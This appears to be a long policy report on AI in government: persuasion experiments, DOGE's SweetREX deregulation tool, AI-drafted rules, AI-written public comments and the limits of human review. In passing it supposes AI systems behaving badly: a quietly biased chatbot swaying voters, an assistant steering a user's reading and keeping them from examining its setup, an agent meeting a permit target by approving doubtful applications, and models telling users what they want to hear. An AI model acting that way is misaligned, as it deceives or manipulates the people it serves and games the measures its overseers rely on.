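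Few people want to talk to a campaign's chatbot, but hundreds of millions talk to a general one every week, sometimes about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in their study of debaters. If a fifth of American adults discussed a ballot issue with one before a vote, and every conversation was as persuasive as those in the immigration experiment and pushed in the same direction, national opinion would be about 1 point different a month later. That is nearly fifty times the effect of the advertising campaign. Moving 1% of voters from one side to the other changes the margin by 2 points, which is more than the popular-vote margin in the 2024 presidential election.

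This is an extreme case, because the main AI companies would all have to push the same side and their users would have to keep trusting them. But it means a company that quietly biased a popular chatbot could sway the public far more than a campaign that bought adverts for its own chatbot.

### Convergence on truth, or cheap propaganda

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse. His best guess is much better, with people largely converging on the truth wherever there is a truth to find. He argues that hardly anyone would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them, and points out that even the Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda*, which means "truth". If people can tell which AI systems are honest, many will choose those.

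He also describes how AI could help people promote false ideas. This is difficult today partly because few experts will defend such ideas. Very few scientists, for instance, will argue that the Earth is only a few thousand years old. With cheap AI labour, anyone could produce deep, consistent and attractive arguments for almost any position.

People could also choose to cut themselves off from other views. Someone who is certain of their religion or politics might ask an AI assistant to help them keep their values, and it would then manage what they read and hear. One of its first steps might be to stop them from thinking about how it was set up. Shulman worries that this could lock in beliefs so that neither evidence nor further reflection would ever change them.

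Shulman imagines a ruling party that scores people for loyalty and uses AI to raise the scores, until the next generation of leaders sincerely believes the propaganda. He suggests refusing to supply such regimes with powerful models, but admits that this fails once equally powerful models are free to download. Wiblin is more hopeful about open societies, because most people he knows would find it creepy to close themselves off from contrary information. Shulman says he has a lot of hope for that too.

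The experiments give each forecast some support. Much of the persuasion came from factual claims, most of which were true, but people were very bad at noticing the false ones. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Shulman's optimism depends on people learning over years which systems deserve their trust, and a 14-minute conversation with a stranger cannot test that. The experiments do show that people would have to rely on a system's reputation, because they cannot tell from a conversation whether its claims are true.

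### Consent for deregulation

Of these experiments, the one that came closest to testing support for a looser rule was in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding in 2024 whether to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues recruited about 500 people. Compared with a control group, strong opponents who heard the chatbot's case for legalisation moved 15 points towards it, and strong supporters who heard the case against moved about 6 points away from it. People with less fixed views ended up 23 points apart, depending on which side the chatbot argued.

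Some of the effect spread to people's views on legalising drugs in general, but not to their views on cannabis. The AI may have been better at arguing for the looser rule than against it, but there were only 99 strong opponents, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

AI can also win support for stricter rules. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that messages written by AI changed people's views on policies including a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. Overall, the evidence suggests only that AI can raise support for relaxing a particular rule among the people who talk to it, mostly for a few weeks, and that the rule's defenders can use AI too. Such a brief gain would help most with a ballot measure, where the campaign knows the date of the vote, and much less with a repeal that has to keep a majority for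 a year.

None of these experiments tested whether AI could win consent for a broad programme of deregulation. Legalising psychedelics mainly affects people who choose to take them, whereas a weaker rule on drinking water or reactor safety affects everyone nearby, and people can be hard to win over when the risk is local. In November 2026, for example, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. The experiments also did not test whether support for a looser rule survives an accident. Congress tightened the drug laws in 1938 and again in 1962 after disasters that no amount of factual argument could have made voters overlook.

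## Writing and repealing rules with AI

An agency can repeal many of its own regulations without a vote in Congress if it follows the same steps it took to write them. Most of the work in those steps is reading and writing, and since 2025 American officials have used AI, or planned to, in every step.

### Finding rules to cut

The most ambitious attempt came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led early in President Trump's second term. In July 2025 the press obtained DOGE's plan to have an AI tool examine about 200,000 federal regulations and delete half of them by the first anniversary of the inauguration. DOGE projected savings of $1.5 trillion (Thubron, *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*).

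Records from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which the campaign group Democracy Forward obtained through freedom-of-information requests, show how the tool worked. They include HUD's guide for reviewers, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). SweetREX, named after DOGE associate Christopher Sweet, produced a spreadsheet with one row for each section of the regulations. Each row recorded whether the model had found that a statute required the section, and why. Policy staff and lawyers then marked whether they agreed.

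DOGE gave the model nine criteria. Several were legal, such as whether a section went beyond the best reading of its statute (the *Loper Bright* test). Three were about policy, such as whether a section's costs to private parties appeared to outweigh its public benefits. Deletion was the default, and reviewers had to write three or four sentences of explanation to keep a section that the tool had marked for deletion, but only one to delete a section that it would have kept.

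The spreadsheet's central question, whether a statute requires each section, was also too narrow. Congress often allows an agency to make a rule without requiring it to, so a section that no statute requires may still be lawful. To repeal it, the agency has to explain why the public is better off without it. In 1983 the Supreme Court threw out the repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts because the agency had not explained itself adequately. Before repealing a section the software flags, an official still has to decide that it should go, for reasons a court will accept.

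More modest versions of the idea have wider support. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* argues for using AI to point staff to duplication and departures from statute in the federal code. In 2023 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, considered similar tools for finding outdated rules and wrong cross-references. A lawyer can check a suspected duplicate in minutes. In January 2026 a Republican congressman introduced a bill that would require the White House budget office to run such a review every year but leave the decision on each rule to the agency, according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026).

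### Drafting and cost estimates

Once HUD's reviewers had finished, SweetREX could turn the spreadsheet into a marked-up regulation and two versions of the public notice, one for the normal comment procedure and one for a direct final rule. A direct final rule is a shortcut for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. DOGE estimated that drafting a section took a lawyer ten hours without the tool and half an hour with it.

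The US Department of Transportation also planned to draft new rules this way. In December 2025, more than 100 of its staff watched a demonstration of Google's Gemini, and ProPublica reported the plan the next month from records and interviews with six of them. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the federal code, which is the legally binding part. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "we want good enough" and that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

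An agency gives its reasons for a rule in the preamble, which judges read to decide whether the rule stands. One employee remembered the presenter dismissing most of what goes into a preamble as "word salad". An official with legal authority still has to issue the rule, identify the statute behind it and defend the agency's reasons.

By January 2026 the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. ProPublica did not name the rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has since been published. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the department was using AI agents in August to categorise public comments and detect their tone. This is useful, but far short of producing a new rule every month. Two of the administration's top technology officials had told ProPublica they were sceptical of the department's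 claim to be leading the way, and one called it marketing.

Executive orders require agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of significant rules. SweetREX was supposed to include "basic" estimates from the start and complex ones a month or so later. Estimates are easy to produce, but people usually dispute the assumptions behind them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), an analysis of the savings the administration claimed for 2025, found that outsiders could not verify most of the total because the government had not published its worksheets. AI estimates will be just as hard to check if agencies don't publish how they were calculated.

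### Sorting comments and writing replies

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, Lee reports. At HUD, DOGE estimated that the AI tool SweetREX would cut the time a lawyer needed to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments on a section from ten hours to 12 minutes.

The first figure, ten hours for 100,000 comments, cannot be right, since it allows about a third of a second for each. In *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the assumptions were "wildly incorrect" and that the work often took weeks even when the department was in a hurry. Many comments are identical form letters, which software can group without much risk. But in 12 minutes a person could read only a summary of the rest.

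Staff would then choose which arguments to include in the final rule, and the tool would draft it. But the law requires agencies to respond to every significant comment, including those they would rather ignore. If the software misses one, a court may strike down the rule.

Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, proposes that agencies avoid using AI wherever checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but checking that it is consistent with every relevant decision means doing the research again. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, is unsure whether reviewing public comments meets this standard. He suggests running the software on old rulemakings and comparing its summaries with what the agency's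 staff found at the time. An agency could do this in a few weeks, and the results would be a better guide to whether AI can review comments than DOGE's estimates or general complaints about AI errors, which quickly become outdated as models improve.

### What became of the cuts

The deadline for deleting 100,000 regulations passed in January 2026. A person familiar with HUD's records told FedScoop that neither those records nor the Federal Register shows whether the department wrote or repealed any rule based on SweetREX's recommendations. HUD's public list of its AI uses doesn't include the tool.

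The administration counted 646 deregulatory actions across the government in its first eight months. The GW Regulatory Studies Center found that 428 of these dealt with guidance, policy letters and internal documents. Only 218 changed the federal code, and most of those removed obsolete text, such as tobacco rules for programmes that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. By mid-March 2026 at least 17 actions were large enough to affect the economy by $100 million or more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026). In July the administration published a new plan that projected the same $1.5 trillion in savings as DOGE's but targeted 702 rules, as Revell reports in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (2026). One rule can cover many sections, so this figure isn't directly comparable with DOGE's 100,000 sections,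 but the new plan is much less ambitious.

Evidence of AI-assisted repeal is firmer for guidance, which agencies can withdraw without a comment period. The Department of Veterans Affairs has released records confirming that it used AI to repeal guidance documents, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. AI has probably made the most difference where agencies already had few procedural steps to follow.

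The GW Regulatory Studies Center also partly attributes the shortfall to established firms, which often want to keep rules they complain about because the cost of complying keeps out new competitors. Faster software would not change that incentive. A tool that searches for burdens on business will flag those rules, and the firms may then lobby to save them.

### What stays slow

Government Executive (2025) reported that repealing a regulation typically takes a year. By DOGE's own figures, SweetREX would save a lawyer about 29 hours per section, or less than four working days. This would barely shorten a single repeal, because the White House reviews, the comment period and the wait before the change takes effect would all remain.

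Saving lawyers' time matters more for an agency repealing many rules at once, since the waiting periods can run at the same time. If DOGE's figures were right, repealing 100,000 sections would take about 1,400 fewer lawyer-years. Agencies would then be short of people to check the drafts. Ascher argues that agencies should produce AI text only as fast as their staff can properly review it, which would rule out most of the gains DOGE promised.

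Lawsuits add more time. The administration's biggest repeal so far is the Environmental Protection Agency's withdrawal of its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for regulating them. More than three dozen states and localities are challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Bloomberg Law. AI could help both the agency and its challengers write better arguments, but judges will still need time to decide the case.

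Officials also hoped SweetREX would write new statutes, according to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). Drafting is a small part of the time a statute takes, because both houses of Congress still have to pass it.

The United Arab Emirates has fewer of these obstacles. Its Federal National Council can debate and amend a bill, but the rulers can enact it without the council's consent. In April 2025 the government announced that AI would help write new laws and revise old ones, drawing on a database that links legislation with court judgments and government services, according to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). The government aims to cut the legislative cycle from months to weeks, according to an official page on UAE Legislation.

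Nineteen months later the government was still developing the system. WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026) reports that the government aims to speed up the cycle by up to 70%, which would cut ten months to as little as three. The minister in charge said that humans would still make the decisions. The published principles also put the coherence and clarity of legislation ahead of speed, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. In September 2026 the government launched a related system of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation for ministers, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). So even a government with little formal opposition has started using AI for advice before using it to make laws.

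### Whether a model's reasons can survive in court

Judges ask whether an agency considered the relevant factors and gave reasons that fit the evidence. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, said in Lee's report that it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. If so, an agency that relied on one may be unable to show that it reasoned at all. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that agencies and courts need at least to know how the model was trained, so they can judge whether it absorbed factors the law tells the agency to ignore. The post adds that the federal rules for buying commercial products, which cover most outside AI systems, are badly suited to getting that information.

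The best reply is that agencies already delegate much of this work. Another post on Notice & Comment points out that they frequently hire contractors to read and summarise comments, so the difference with AI is speed and scale. Nobody can directly inspect a contractor's reasoning either. Judges normally review the published reasons without asking which junior lawyer drafted them, and on this view an accurate and complete explanation should stand whether a person or an AI wrote it.

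This reply is convincing when a model only drafts and sorts, but much less so when it has effectively chosen the result. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the government from adding a citizenship question to the census because the official reason appeared to be contrived. If an agency started by presuming that rules should be deleted and had a model write the justification afterwards, a challenger could make a similar argument, and a spreadsheet like HUD's would be good evidence for it. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports using AI to find rules to cut, accepts that a court might also strike down a rule full of errors, even if they were minor and easy to correct.

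As far as is known, no court has yet decided whether a rule is invalid because an AI model supplied its reasoning. In August 2026, the former officials in Lee's report were still warning about what judges might do. Secrecy may partly explain the lack of cases, since people cannot challenge a use of AI that they don't know about. Ascher has suggested that members of the public use the comment period to ask agencies how they used AI. Agencies may not have to disclose every use, but they probably have to give a reasoned answer to arguments for doing so.

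### Comments written by AI

Companies and campaigners can use the same technology to influence agencies. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, had an early model write to members of Congress on behalf of companies that their bills might affect. The first letter was polite and did little for the company. Nay then told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to give broader reasons for them, and the results read much more like a lobbyist's letters.

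Fake comments are older than these models, as Nay notes. In 2017 bots overwhelmed the Federal Communications Commission's comment system during its debate on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Two years later a student, Max Weiss, submitted 1,001 computer-generated comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid health programme. They made up more than half of the comments received, and volunteers he asked to pick them out did no better than chance. He told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

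In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, narrowly rejected rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some said they had not written to the board. The rules had other powerful opponents, so the comments may not have decided the vote, but board members could not have known how many of the people named on them really objected.

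In federal rulemaking, the number of comments is supposed to matter less than their content, because an agency has to answer arguments rather than count votes. Ten thousand copies of one complaint need only one reply. With AI, a group can easily produce hundreds of different technical objections, and the agency has to consider each one that might be significant. Industry and interest groups already use comments mainly to preserve arguments for later lawsuits, according to Notice & Comment, so every extra objection is a possible ground for a challenge. A group that could once afford to fight one rule might now prepare cases against several, although it would still need to show that each rule harmed someone it represents.

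If AI makes objections easy to write, direct final rules would also become less useful. Agencies normally withdraw such a rule if anyone files a significant adverse comment, and a campaigner could use a chatbot to write one for every direct final rule.

Agencies can use AI to respond. The National Academy of Public Administration suggests using it to group comments by theme and identify those that may come from fake sources. Detecting fakes is harder, since a real person may use AI to express a real opinion better, and an agency that discarded such a comment could lose in court for ignoring it. Checking with the sender, as the Californian staff did, distinguishes real comments from fake ones but takes much longer. ProPublica reports that Justin Ubert, a technology official at the Federal Transit Administration, predicts that people will eventually do little more than monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".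 For public comments, this would mean AI answering comments written by AI, with an official signing the result.

### Could AI make agencies easier to inspect?

Caputo thinks AI could instead give the public more control over agencies. His "fourth settlement" would follow three earlier bargains between expert agencies and their overseers, reached in the railway age, the New Deal era and the years around *Chevron*. Those bargains relied on procedure, whereas AI could let overseers examine an agency's reasoning directly. It could translate technical material, identify the assumptions behind a conclusion, and answer questions about a record too large for anyone to read. For example, a judge's clerk could ask which studies the EPA's new limit on fine particles depended on and how the limit would change without them.

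Caputo proposes three legal changes to go with this. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system that contributes to a decision, recording its purpose, versions and test results. When an update to the system amounts to changing the rule it applies, the agency would have to repeat the legal procedure. Finally, judges would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards, rather than to expertise as such. An agency could often reuse one audit for many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. He thinks current technology could support all this after careful testing, but considers it more speculative to have AI verify whether an agency's conclusions are correct.

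The HUD records are a small test of the idea, with mixed results. They show the criteria, the presumption that rules should be deleted, and how many sentences a reviewer had to write to save one. A team of human deregulators might have had the same bias without writing it down. But the public saw these instructions only because an outside group asked for them, and HUD withheld more than 100 other documents on how DOGE had used AI to pick regulations, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. HUD relied on an exemption that protects officials' internal discussions, which agencies may waive but seldom have a reason to.

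Caputo's proposal to tie judicial deference to audits would give agencies a reason to open their systems to inspection, because doing so would make them more likely to win in court. Judges or Congress would first have to adopt the idea, though, and the Supreme Court has recently been reducing deference to agencies. Congress could require the files by statute without waiting for the courts.

A model's explanation can be fluent but have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and Ascher warns that models tend to give answers that users want to hear. Overseers would do better to test an agency's conclusion by changing an assumption and rerunning the analysis than to ask the agency's model for an explanation. They would need the agency's data and, preferably, an AI system that the agency had not chosen.

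AI could slow rulemaking by making rules easier to inspect. Agencies already write long preambles to protect themselves from lawsuits, and opponents with AI would find more weaknesses to sue over. An agency with the same tools could answer each one in advance, but a 200-page preamble might then grow to 2,000 pages, which judges could read only with AI's help.

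## How agencies would be staffed and organised

Most officials apply existing rules, for instance by deciding benefit claims, checking tax returns or inspecting factories. Many others supervise them, and few write regulations. If AI could do this work, an agency might need far fewer officials, and different people would make the important decisions.

### Why agencies have so many layers

The standard explanation for why agencies divide their work is that one person can think through only so much. Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organisations, argued that officials can consider only a few options at a time, remember imperfectly and have little time for each decision. He called this bounded rationality. With the work divided, as Caputo points out, a scientist at the Environmental Protection Agency can model how soot spreads without knowing the law, because the agency's lawyers know it.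 A claims examiner at the Social Security Administration can apply the criteria for a benefit without designing them.

When an agency divides work among specialists, managers have to coordinate and check them, because specialists struggle to understand one another and each has aims that only partly match the agency's. A manager can supervise only so many people. If the limit is eight, an agency with 4,096 caseworkers needs 512 managers, 64 people to manage those, eight above them and one at the top, which makes 585 supervisors in four layers.

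Written procedure helps managers for the same reason it helps judges and legislators. A manager who can't judge an expert's decision can still see whether the expert recorded her reasons. In his classic early twentieth-century description of modern bureaucracy, the German sociologist Max Weber counted files and learnable rules among its defining features, along with fixed responsibilities, a hierarchy and trained full-time staff.

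AI that could judge cases cheaply would weaken the case for this structure. An agency can copy software whenever cases pile up, and the software can record every step for a supervisor to search. Cutting staff alone would remove few layers of management, since the imaginary agency would still need three with only 512 caseworkers. Better checking would remove more. If logs let each manager follow 64 people or AI systems instead of eight, the original 4,096 caseworkers would need only two layers and 65 supervisors.

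### Discretion moves to whoever configures the system

Scholars of public administration classify agencies by who exercises discretion. In a street-level bureaucracy, the police officers or caseworkers who meet the public exercise it. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle each case, but mostly by entering facts into a program that steers the outcome. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides routine cases, as when a speed camera triggers an automatic fine, and the people who design the system hold most of the discretion.

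Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect advanced AI to push agencies towards the system-level kind. They build on earlier work about "artificial discretion", the use of AI for tasks that used to call for an official's judgement. The AI may produce or simplify data, advise a person who decides, or decide alone. For older, narrower AI, the literature recommended letting it decide alone only when cases were clear, repeatable and fairly simple. Bullock, Hammond and Krier think advanced AI would remove that limit because it would be cheaper than officials and at least as good at nearly every task. They expect agencies to give most decisions to AI by default, with officials directing fleets of AI agents and approving or rejecting the results.

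An agency staffed by AI might become one vast system that copies itself as work comes in and shares information internally, with hardly any hierarchy. Or it might keep the separate offices Max Weber described and put an AI agent in each. Keeping the offices would probably make it easier for a court or a legislature to see which part of the agency did what, though the agency would probably be somewhat slower.

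Bullock and colleagues use a Tesla recall to show how automation affects discretion. In 2022 the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall a version of its self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, who do it regularly. It is illegal, but police officers decide case by case whether to enforce the law. With self-driving software, somebody has to choose in advance for every car, and the regulator can see the choice. Similarly, a caseworker may overlook a late form from a bereaved claimant, but an automated agency would do so only if its designers allowed it. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit in strict enforcement, because it would expose laws that work only when officials ignore them. But Congress would then have to amend those laws, which is slow.

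A system's design can also determine who bears the burden of enforcement without any official intending it. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, uses software to open audits by post. The agency targets people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. It therefore audits these claimants at a high rate, which especially affects Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues expect more capable AI to consider context and handle rich people's complicated returns. It probably could, but the agency would still have to decide whom to audit first.

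Centralising judgement also means that one mistake can affect far more cases. A misconfigured system gets everyone's case wrong, possibly across several agencies if they all use the same model, whereas a caseworker who misreads a rule gets only her own cases wrong. If somebody notices the system's error, one correction fixes it everywhere. An agency also cannot discipline an AI system as it would an official, so responsibility has to rest with the organisation. The three writers suggest that the most important concern may be that very few people would end up in control, which could force a country out of the "narrow corridor" between a strong state and a free society.

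### The "agentic state"

The most detailed plan for such a government is *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025). Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, was chief information officer of Estonia, one of the most digital states in the world. The paper is about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, and it compares the coming change to the invention of the bureaucratic state in the nineteenth century.

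One white paper proposes that officials set measurable goals and AI agents work out how to meet them. One agent might have to approve 90% of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards. Another might decide routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy and explain each decision in plain language. Agents would pass the most complex or novel cases to people, who would also supervise the system and adjust its goals. Because the agents would log every decision, corrupt officials would have fewer chances to sell favours. The paper predicts "slimmer organisations" and a massive effort to retrain staff.

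Staff savings could be much smaller than the share of cases that AI agents take over. Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases, of which 900 take an hour each and 100 take nine hours each. Agents that decide all the easy cases handle 90% of the total but do only half the work. New officials also learn the job on easy cases, so an agency that automated those cases would need another way to train people to judge the hard ones.

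An agent that has to approve 90% of permits within ten days can reach the target by approving doubtful applications, so the agency has to measure separately, and at least as carefully, whether the approved applications meet the standards. Ilves and colleagues propose that agencies publish error rates and fairness figures for as long as a service runs. They also want agents to log their reasoning, but models' explanations can be unreliable, so a record of what the agent did would be better evidence.

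The white paper gives no dates. It says that most governments are a decade away from matching ordinary good practice in business computing, before they start on agents. Interns and assistants already prepare decisions that a responsible official signs, but nobody has settled when an agent's output should legally count as an official act, and the paper leaves that question open. An expanded version with more than 20 further contributors followed at the 2025 Tallinn Digital Summit, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Agentic State*.

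### The adoption gap

Other writers worry more that governments will adopt AI too slowly. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US government is falling behind private companies and that the gap will probably widen. Agencies have few technical staff, old computer systems, scattered data and complicated purchasing rules, and officials who try something new take a risk for little reward. Companies have to adapt or lose business, and those that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use the next version of the technology.

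If an agency's AI is always a year behind the AI companies use, the gap in the length of tasks they can complete will still grow as AI improves. Suppose that length doubles every four months, roughly the pace METR has measured since 2024. The agency's AI would then handle tasks an eighth as long as those companies' AI could handle. When companies had AI for eight-hour tasks, the agency would have it for one-hour tasks. A year later the figures would be 64 hours and eight, so the gap would have grown from seven hours to 56.

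Vaintrob fears two outcomes. In one, the government never catches up and becomes too weak to act. It cannot follow what AI companies are doing, let alone check it, and the companies end up regulating themselves. In the other, a crisis or a sudden change of priorities makes the government adopt advanced AI in a rush, with little testing and few staff who understand it. By then the systems would be more capable and so more dangerous to deploy carelessly, and there might be fewer companies to buy from, which would weaken the government's bargaining position. She concludes that gradual adoption now is safer, though she supports this with reasoning rather than data, and she accepts that steady adoption could lead officials to want more automation than they can safely manage.

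Because she doubts the government will speed up enough, she also proposes preparing outside it. Independent auditors could test AI models if the government could not. Standby teams of experts could move into agencies in an emergency, bringing tools that others had already tested.

These preparations could easily come too late. An expert on standby still needs a security clearance, access to the agency's data and someone with authority to buy the tools, and Vaintrob lists all of these among the causes of delay. The teams would also need money years before the crisis, when few people would see a reason for them. Independent auditors avoid some of these problems because they can start work now, but they can only inspect companies that let them in, unless a law requires companies to give them access.

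Critics also argue that the US lacks strong AI rules because politicians don't want them, and that an agency dependent on AI companies would be even less willing to restrict them. Vaintrob's case partly answers this, because a government without its own experts depends even more on its suppliers. But she doesn't show that better-equipped officials would choose to regulate.

### Where adoption stands

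US federal agencies publish a list of their AI uses every year. The 2025 list contains 3,611, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) starts from a higher figure for 2024 and puts the growth at 69%. Some of the increase comes from clearer reporting rules and some from a jump at the space agency NASA. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that new uses probably contributed too.

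The total is a poor measure of how much government work AI does, because a meeting summariser and a system that screens thousands of claims each count as one use. Nearly 60% of the uses whose status is known were still pilots or had not reached the pilot stage, and the list leaves out any AI use by DOGE. The number of high-impact uses, 445, is more relevant here. These are uses in which the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of them.

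Agencies are supposed to report how they test and monitor high-impact systems and how people can appeal. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards are missing or only the paperwork. Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed systems whose origin is known. Since the start of 2025 the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise, so it is short of people who could check the contractors' work.

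Time savings so far look modest. A State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week on average, or 5% of a 40-hour week. That is useful, but it does not justify removing a layer of management.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has changed its structure much more than its use of AI. In May 2025 the president ordered it to organise itself for faster licensing. The reorganisation that followed is its most significant since 1987, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026). The new structure has three main lines of business, for new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste, and the changes were due to begin in summer 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh,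 said in its announcement (NRC, 2026) that the reorganisation should also make safety programmes more consistent across regional offices. That consistency would reduce the offices' discretion even without AI.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also reorganised its technology office in June 2026. Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, reports that data analysts once scattered across the agency now belong to one branch, while technical staff work inside the programme offices to find uses for AI. The agency publicly lists only four uses. Its chief AI officer said she would count it a success if inspectors spent less time on administration, but not if the agency simply had five more tools. The NRC lost roughly 500 employees, net, between July 2024 and June 2026, according to an official audit covered in Nuclear News' *NRC reviews first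 100 days after reorganization*. At the NRC, politics rather than AI has driven the reorganisation.

Good software may not be enough if an agency doesn't also change how it acts on the results. Bullock and colleagues describe an experiment in India in which a tax department used a machine-learning model to find fake firms set up to evade tax. Inspectors visited the firms it flagged and confirmed that they did not exist. But the department had no clear process for acting on the flags, and its follow-up was late and inconsistent.

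In Germany, the difficulty comes earlier, when projects need approval. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six federal, state and municipal agencies. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility can each veto a project. They review it when something changes, such as the type of data it uses, and then largely leave it alone. Some officials cut back their projects before showing them to these units. Projects went better where the reviewers sat on the same steering team as the developers. The officials were all recruited through a course that one of the researchers runs, and they are too few to represent the whole German state, but their account fits the American complaints about caution and procedure.

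Approving a system once suits a database better than an agent that acts all day. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the staff who work alongside agents would have to supervise them continuously, but their interviews suggest that those staff already have too much to do.

### How human review fails as volume rises

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that his department could no longer have people supervise AI agents because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let agents run unsupervised only with minimal privileges, on continuously monitored networks and with a strong risk management system. At the same conference, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection still wanted people in the loop.

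Rojas is responsible for computer security, and his conditions make sense there because they limit the damage an agent can do to a network. They would not help an agency find out whether an agent had wrongly refused someone a farm loan. Agencies usually promise that a person will review each decision of that kind, but the promise means little once reviewers have too many decisions to examine each one properly.

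An official might decide 20 benefit claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. Her agency might then bring in AI that prepares the decisions with 97% accuracy, the level in the white paper, and ask her to approve them.

| Cases per reviewer per day | Time for each case | Wrong decisions she should catch per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 minutes | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 3 |
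| 400 | 1 minute 12 seconds | 12 |
| 2,000 | 14 seconds | 60 |

If an official needs ten minutes to read a file properly, she can review 48 cases in an eight-hour day. If she decided 20 cases a day before the agency used AI, it now gets at most 2.4 times as many decisions from her, however fast the AI is. To get more, the agency has to hire reviewers or accept that she signs files she has not read. An agency that is cutting staff will be tempted to do the second.

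More accurate AI makes it harder for a human reviewer to stay alert. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time and she reviews 48 cases a day, she would see a wrong decision about once every 21 working days, and most people would stop looking closely after weeks of correct answers. She also has a reason not to object, because she has to explain herself if she overrules the system. Shulman hoped that trusted AI would protect officials from blame when they follow good advice, but it would equally protect a reviewer who approves a bad decision.

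The American rules may even reward human reviews that achieve nothing. A use counts as high-impact only if the AI is the principal basis for the decision, so adding a human signature can exempt a system from the safeguards for high-impact uses. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. Brookings reports that in more than half of these cases, agencies explained that the AI was not the principal basis. Some of those decisions may be sound, but the test depends on how much the reviewer contributes, which nobody seems to measure.

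Agencies can have officials review fewer cases and review them well. If the AI refers one case in ten to an official, someone responsible for 400 cases a day has 40 to read and 12 minutes for each. This works when the AI refers the cases it is likely to get wrong, because nobody reads the other 360, including any it gets wrong with high confidence.

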